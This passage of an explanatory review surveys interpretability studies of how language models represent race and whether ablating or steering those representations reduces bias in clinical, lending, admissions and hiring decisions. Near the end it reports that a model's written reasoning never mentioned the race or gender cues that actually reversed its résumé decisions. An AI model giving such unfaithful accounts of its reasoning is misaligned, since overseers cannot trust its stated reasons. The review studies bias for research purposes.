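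### Invented patients and real notes

Ahsan and Wallace also tested whether ablating the latent reduces bias. They first asked the models to invent patients with conditions that strongly activate the latent. The table shows the share of invented patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
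| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Real differences in prevalence can't plausibly explain the original figures. If 13% of the relevant population is Black, a condition would have to be about 38 times as common among Black people for 85% of patients to be Black. For 52% of patients to be Black, it would have to be about seven times as common.

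When a model invents patients with a disease, the share from a given race should match the real share rather than be kept as low as possible. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) compared patients invented by five widely used models with US figures for each disease. All five models departed from the real racial distributions, though GPT-4.1 departed least.

Ablation worked much less well on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models accounts of hospital stays and asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition. They also used cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. Each case had one version with a Black patient and one with a white patient. The table gives the average difference between the versions as an odds ratio, so 1 would mean no difference.

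| Question | Model | Odds of "Yes" for Black patients relative to white patients |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of cocaine abuse? | 2B | 1.16 |
| At risk of gestational hypertension? | 2B | 1.20 |
| At risk of uterine fibroids? | 9B | 1.67 |
| Offer pain medication? | 2B | 1.19 |
| Offer pain medication? | 9B | 0.82 |

The researchers ablated seven race latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This made no difference in three of the five tests and reduced the log-odds gap by about a tenth for fibroids and a sixth for gestational hypertension. Ablating race latents in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests, but in the cocaine test it overcorrected against white patients.

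Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a simple task may depend on a few race latents, while in a realistic task, race is spread out and entangled with medical concepts. The type of answer may also matter. A model that invents a patient has to write a race, so ablating a latent that promotes the word "Black" affects the answer directly. In the realistic tasks, the note already states the race and the answer is "Yes" or "No".

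The researchers may also have missed some latents, since they chose latents by their descriptions, which can be inaccurate. One of the nine in the larger model had the description "The patient being of Russian ethnicity or speaking Russian", but a manual check showed that it responded to any ethnicity. In the smaller model, a latent with a public label about vehicle repairs often responded to heart valve replacements in clinical notes.

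### A race signal in lending without a race latent

In their mortgage study, where approval rates were equal, Tripathy and Buckmann found a race signal by steering but found no latent for it. They steered Gemma 3 12B with the average difference in activations between applications with Black-associated names and the same applications with White-associated names. In some middle layers, adding this direction at 40 times its natural size turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-associated names into denials. Steering in the opposite direction rarely turned denials for Black-associated names into approvals.

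A push 40 times larger than the effect of a name may disrupt the decision in ways unrelated to race, and the model denied most applications anyway. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built directions from two sets of names associated with the same racial group, which changed far fewer decisions. But these directions were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same numbers gave a weaker push. An unrelated direction of equal length would be a better control.

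The search for harmful prompts provides more convincing evidence that the model can use this information. One system prompt told the model to consider whether an applicant's overall presentation, including name and region, suggested "social credibility". The prompt never mentioned race, but approvals fell to 10% for Black-associated names, compared with 38% for White-associated names.

Tripathy and Buckmann also compared SAE latents in four layers, controlling for income, credit score and other details. They found no racial meaning in any of the latents that differed most between the two groups. They suggest that race may be spread over many latents or that SAEs with about 16,000 latents are too small.

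The clinical and lending SAEs were about the same size, so size alone can't explain why only one study found a race latent. A discharge summary can contain many cues, whereas a mortgage application contains a single name. The clinical probe also used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the lending study focused on activations at the end of the prompt. A latent that responds briefly to a name could be inactive by then, even if other parts of the model have already used the information.

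### Race directions in admissions and hiring

If a model had one general race detector, a direction found in one kind of decision should also reduce bias in others. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested this with invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each profile gave a few qualifications and a name associated with Asian, Black, Latino or White people. Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 50% of those with Black names.

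The researchers trained a "race subspace", which is a set of directions instead of just one. During training, they replaced the part of applicant A's activation that lay in the subspace with the same part from applicant B:

new activation = (A outside the subspace) + (B inside the subspace)

The subspace was trained so that the model's decision would match the one it would make for an applicant with A's qualifications and B's name. On new pairs of applicants, the two decisions were the same up to 85% of the time.

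To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all groups. Their bias score, which runs from 0 to 50, is the standard deviation of decisions across the four groups for applicants with the same qualifications, averaged over profiles.

| Test | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5 points |
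| Hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | +2 points |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

The race subspace transferred from admissions to hiring, but not to a bulleted list of the same information. The bias score fell with the list because the model rejected almost everyone, which made acceptance rates nearly equal across groups. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation reduced bias almost as much as intervening on the subspace, so the subspace itself may not have mattered.

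The subspace may also contain more than race. It covers 500 of the 2,048 dimensions and was trained only to reproduce changes in decisions. A name can suggest gender or social class as well as race, and the subspace could include anything about a name that affects the decision.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with larger models. They took the difference in mean activations between invented people from different groups, divided each component by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This direction, u, lies partway between the difference in means and Fisher's discriminant. Instead of deleting the component along u, they set it to the midpoint b between the two groups:

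v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

They applied this edit to every word in every layer. Simply deleting the component worked in some models but left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

The test used real résumés with changed names. With simple instructions and a warning against discrimination, four open models showed less than 2 points of racial bias. When the researchers added a description of a real company, one model chose Black candidates for interviews 11 points more often than White candidates. The edit reduced the gap to under 2.5 points in every test and usually to under 1.

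The direction also transferred to a different cue. The researchers replaced the names with membership of a college alumni network, using two historically Black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) and two mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). The models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges by up to 7.6 points, and editing the direction found from names greatly reduced this gap. Names and colleges must therefore affect the decision partly through something they share, probably race, though colleges also differ in prestige.

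A detector that responds to several cues may be useful in hiring, because an employer who wants the model to ignore race will want one edit to work for both names and colleges. But the same edit could also remove information about the quality of a candidate's education. In tests without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model still gives a relevant degree the right weight.

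The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why they got different results on transfer. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan used models with 2 and 3 billion and edited one layer at the last word. Trying both methods on the same models, with both layouts of the profile, would help separate the effects of model size and method.

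### Neurons for race labels and for Russia

Hospital notes sometimes suggest race through a patient's language or country of origin, for example by mentioning an interpreter. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained one probe on sentences that state a patient's race and another on sentences that mention only language or country. They then checked which words each probe's direction would make more likely in the model's output.

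In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for White patients derived from sentences stating their race was linked to the Chinese character for "white". The direction derived from sentences giving their language and country was linked to "Russian" and "Russia", and in Llama 3.1 8B the equivalent direction was linked to "Kremlin", "Putin" and "Moscow". Because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in these sentences, the probe labeled "White" had largely become a detector for Russia.

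Hu and colleagues also looked for neurons in the last four layers whose output vectors were similar to these directions. Some were linked to group names and others to countries, surnames or history. One Qwen neuron for Black patients was linked to "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". This shows that a single neuron can promote related ideas together, but not which words activate it.

The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from language and country alone. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When the researchers set the neurons for the explicit label "Asian" to strongly negative values, Llama classified about 80% of these patients correctly. Doing the same to neurons identified from language and country had less effect.

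This intervention probably suppressed the answer "Asian" without removing the cause of the mistake. On average, Llama's neurons for the explicit label were already negative when it gave the wrong answer, so they weren't pushing it towards "Asian". The test covered only patients the model had misclassified. It would also need to include Asian patients to check that the model can still classify them correctly.

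### Where the findings agree and clash

In all of these studies, race information seems to be spread over many units. The broadest edits, to every layer or to hundreds of dimensions, reduced bias in decisions the most, while ablating a few latents did little. Edits to single latents and small groups of neurons were most effective when the model had to name a race.

In these studies, a model's stated reasoning was also a poor check for bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

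The studies found different results on whether anti-bias instructions help. These prompts worked better than ablation on the realistic clinical tasks, but failed in the hiring tests once the researchers added company details. In Nguyen and Tan's hiring test, telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score from 8.6 to 20.3, and some stronger warnings made it reject everyone. Such instructions therefore need testing on the exact task and model where they will be used.

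The direction of the bias also varied. Nguyen and Tan's Gemma model favored White and Asian applicants, and their Llama model favored Asian and Latino applicants. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, every biased model favored Black candidates. The effect of a race detector therefore depends on how the rest of the model uses its signal for a particular task.

### Which cues belong to race

Whether a race detector counts as bundled depends on what race includes. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose treating race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately, rather than as a single fixed characteristic. A summary on Wasow's website (2015) lists skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples.

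A race detector that responds to neighborhood is bundling if race is only the group a patient reports, but it may be detecting part of the concept if neighborhood is one element of race, as in Sen and Wasow's view. Their view doesn't make every correlated cue an element of race, so treating cocaine use as one would still need a separate justification.

Their two suggested research designs also work for detectors. The first measures the effect of exposure to a racial cue, as the studies of names do. The second varies one element of race within a racial group. For example, a researcher could write notes about Black patients who differ only in their neighborhood and measure how much the latent's activity changes. This would show how strongly the latent responds to each element tested, without settling what race is as a whole.

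Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. This approach suits language models because they can infer a person's race only from the text. Changing the name on a résumé can then be a clear experiment on the model, even though nobody can change a person's race and keep the rest of their life the same.

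Other writers doubt that researchers can isolate the effect of race. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) leaves race out of its analysis because a child's race at birth is correlated with family education, income and neighborhood. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2020), no experimental design can measure the part of an inequality that is due specifically to race.

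This objection is strongest for claims about society. A study that changes only a name still shows how the model responds to names. But the tests of different cues for the same group showed that a model's response to names may not predict its response to dialect or an earlier conversation, so a result for one cue does not estimate the effect of race in general.

### Equal outcomes and equal treatment

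Which cues a model should ignore also depends on the aim. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group:

P(Yes | Black) = P(Yes | white)

Nguyen and Tan instead require the same decision for the same qualifications q:

D(q, Black) = D(q, white)

The two rules can conflict. Suppose 30 of 100 Black patients and 15 of 100 white patients have symptoms that call for a scan. A model that refers everyone with these symptoms satisfies the second rule but not the first. To achieve parity, meaning equal referral rates, it would have to deny scans to 15 Black patients who need them, refer 15 white patients who don't, or do some of both. Ahsan and Wallace reject parity as a goal for their clinical tasks because it could make a model ignore relevant medical differences.

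A third approach uses race as evidence of how common a condition is. If a condition affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, the difference may matter when a doctor knows little else about a patient. But after a test result that multiplies the odds by 100, the probabilities are 96% and 92%. A model that uses prevalence correctly should therefore rely less on race as it gets more information about the patient.

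Ahsan and Wallace asked their models to find evidence in one patient's history, a task for which they consider group averages inappropriate. A condition's prevalence in a group might be relevant to a different task, such as choosing whom to invite for screening. The same latent's response to race could therefore be a fault in the first task and useful in the second.

The same-decision rule also doesn't specify what counts as a qualification (q). A model may treat Howard and Georgetown graduates differently if the college is part of q, but should treat them alike if it is mainly a sign of race. A detector can show that a college activates a race signal, but people have to decide how much the college should count.

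Making a model ignore race doesn't remove every unfair difference in the text. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) reports that stigmatizing language in clinical notes skewed models' decisions in cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. If doctors describe Black patients more negatively, a model could treat those patients worse without using a race detector.

### When a model doesn't represent race

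Removing a race signal could also make some biases worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 models before and after training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They asked the models to match "black" and "white" with pairs of words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would link "black" with the negative word half the time. The 70-billion-parameter model did so 64% of the time before this training and 91% afterwards.

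The trained model did much better when asked directly whether it agreed with such associations, giving biased answers 8% of the time, compared with 50% before training. It also did better on the matching task when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colors, linking Black names with the negative word in 39% of cases.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the trained model treats "black" as a color when the context is ambiguous, so its safeguards against racial bias don't activate. To test this in an 8-billion-parameter model, they copied its activations for the two words into a prompt asking whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The trained model's activations favored "color", while the original model's were about evenly balanced between the two.

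They then replaced the trained model's activations for "black" and "white" with activations from a prompt that was explicitly about race. This reduced the share of biased matches from 97% to 71%. Fine-tuning the early layers to interpret the words as racial cut it to 42%, and cut biased answers to direct questions from 61% to 12%. The fine-tuning examples also discussed racial disparities, so some of the effect may come from teaching the model to be careful about race.

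It is debatable whether the original matches show racial bias, since the model seemed to be representing colors. Sun and colleagues count them as bias because a reader could reasonably interpret them as racial. The task also involves matching isolated words rather than making decisions about people.

These results are consistent with the hiring study, where removing a race signal reduced bias. In that study, the signal from a name or college caused the gap between candidates. In the word-matching task, the negative association was already present when the model treated "black" as a color, and representing race seemed to activate a safeguard against it. A race detector can therefore both cause bias and help prevent it in the same model. Before removing one from a hiring system, an employer should check whether the gap between candidates closes and whether the model still recognizes and refuses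 an openly discriminatory instruction.
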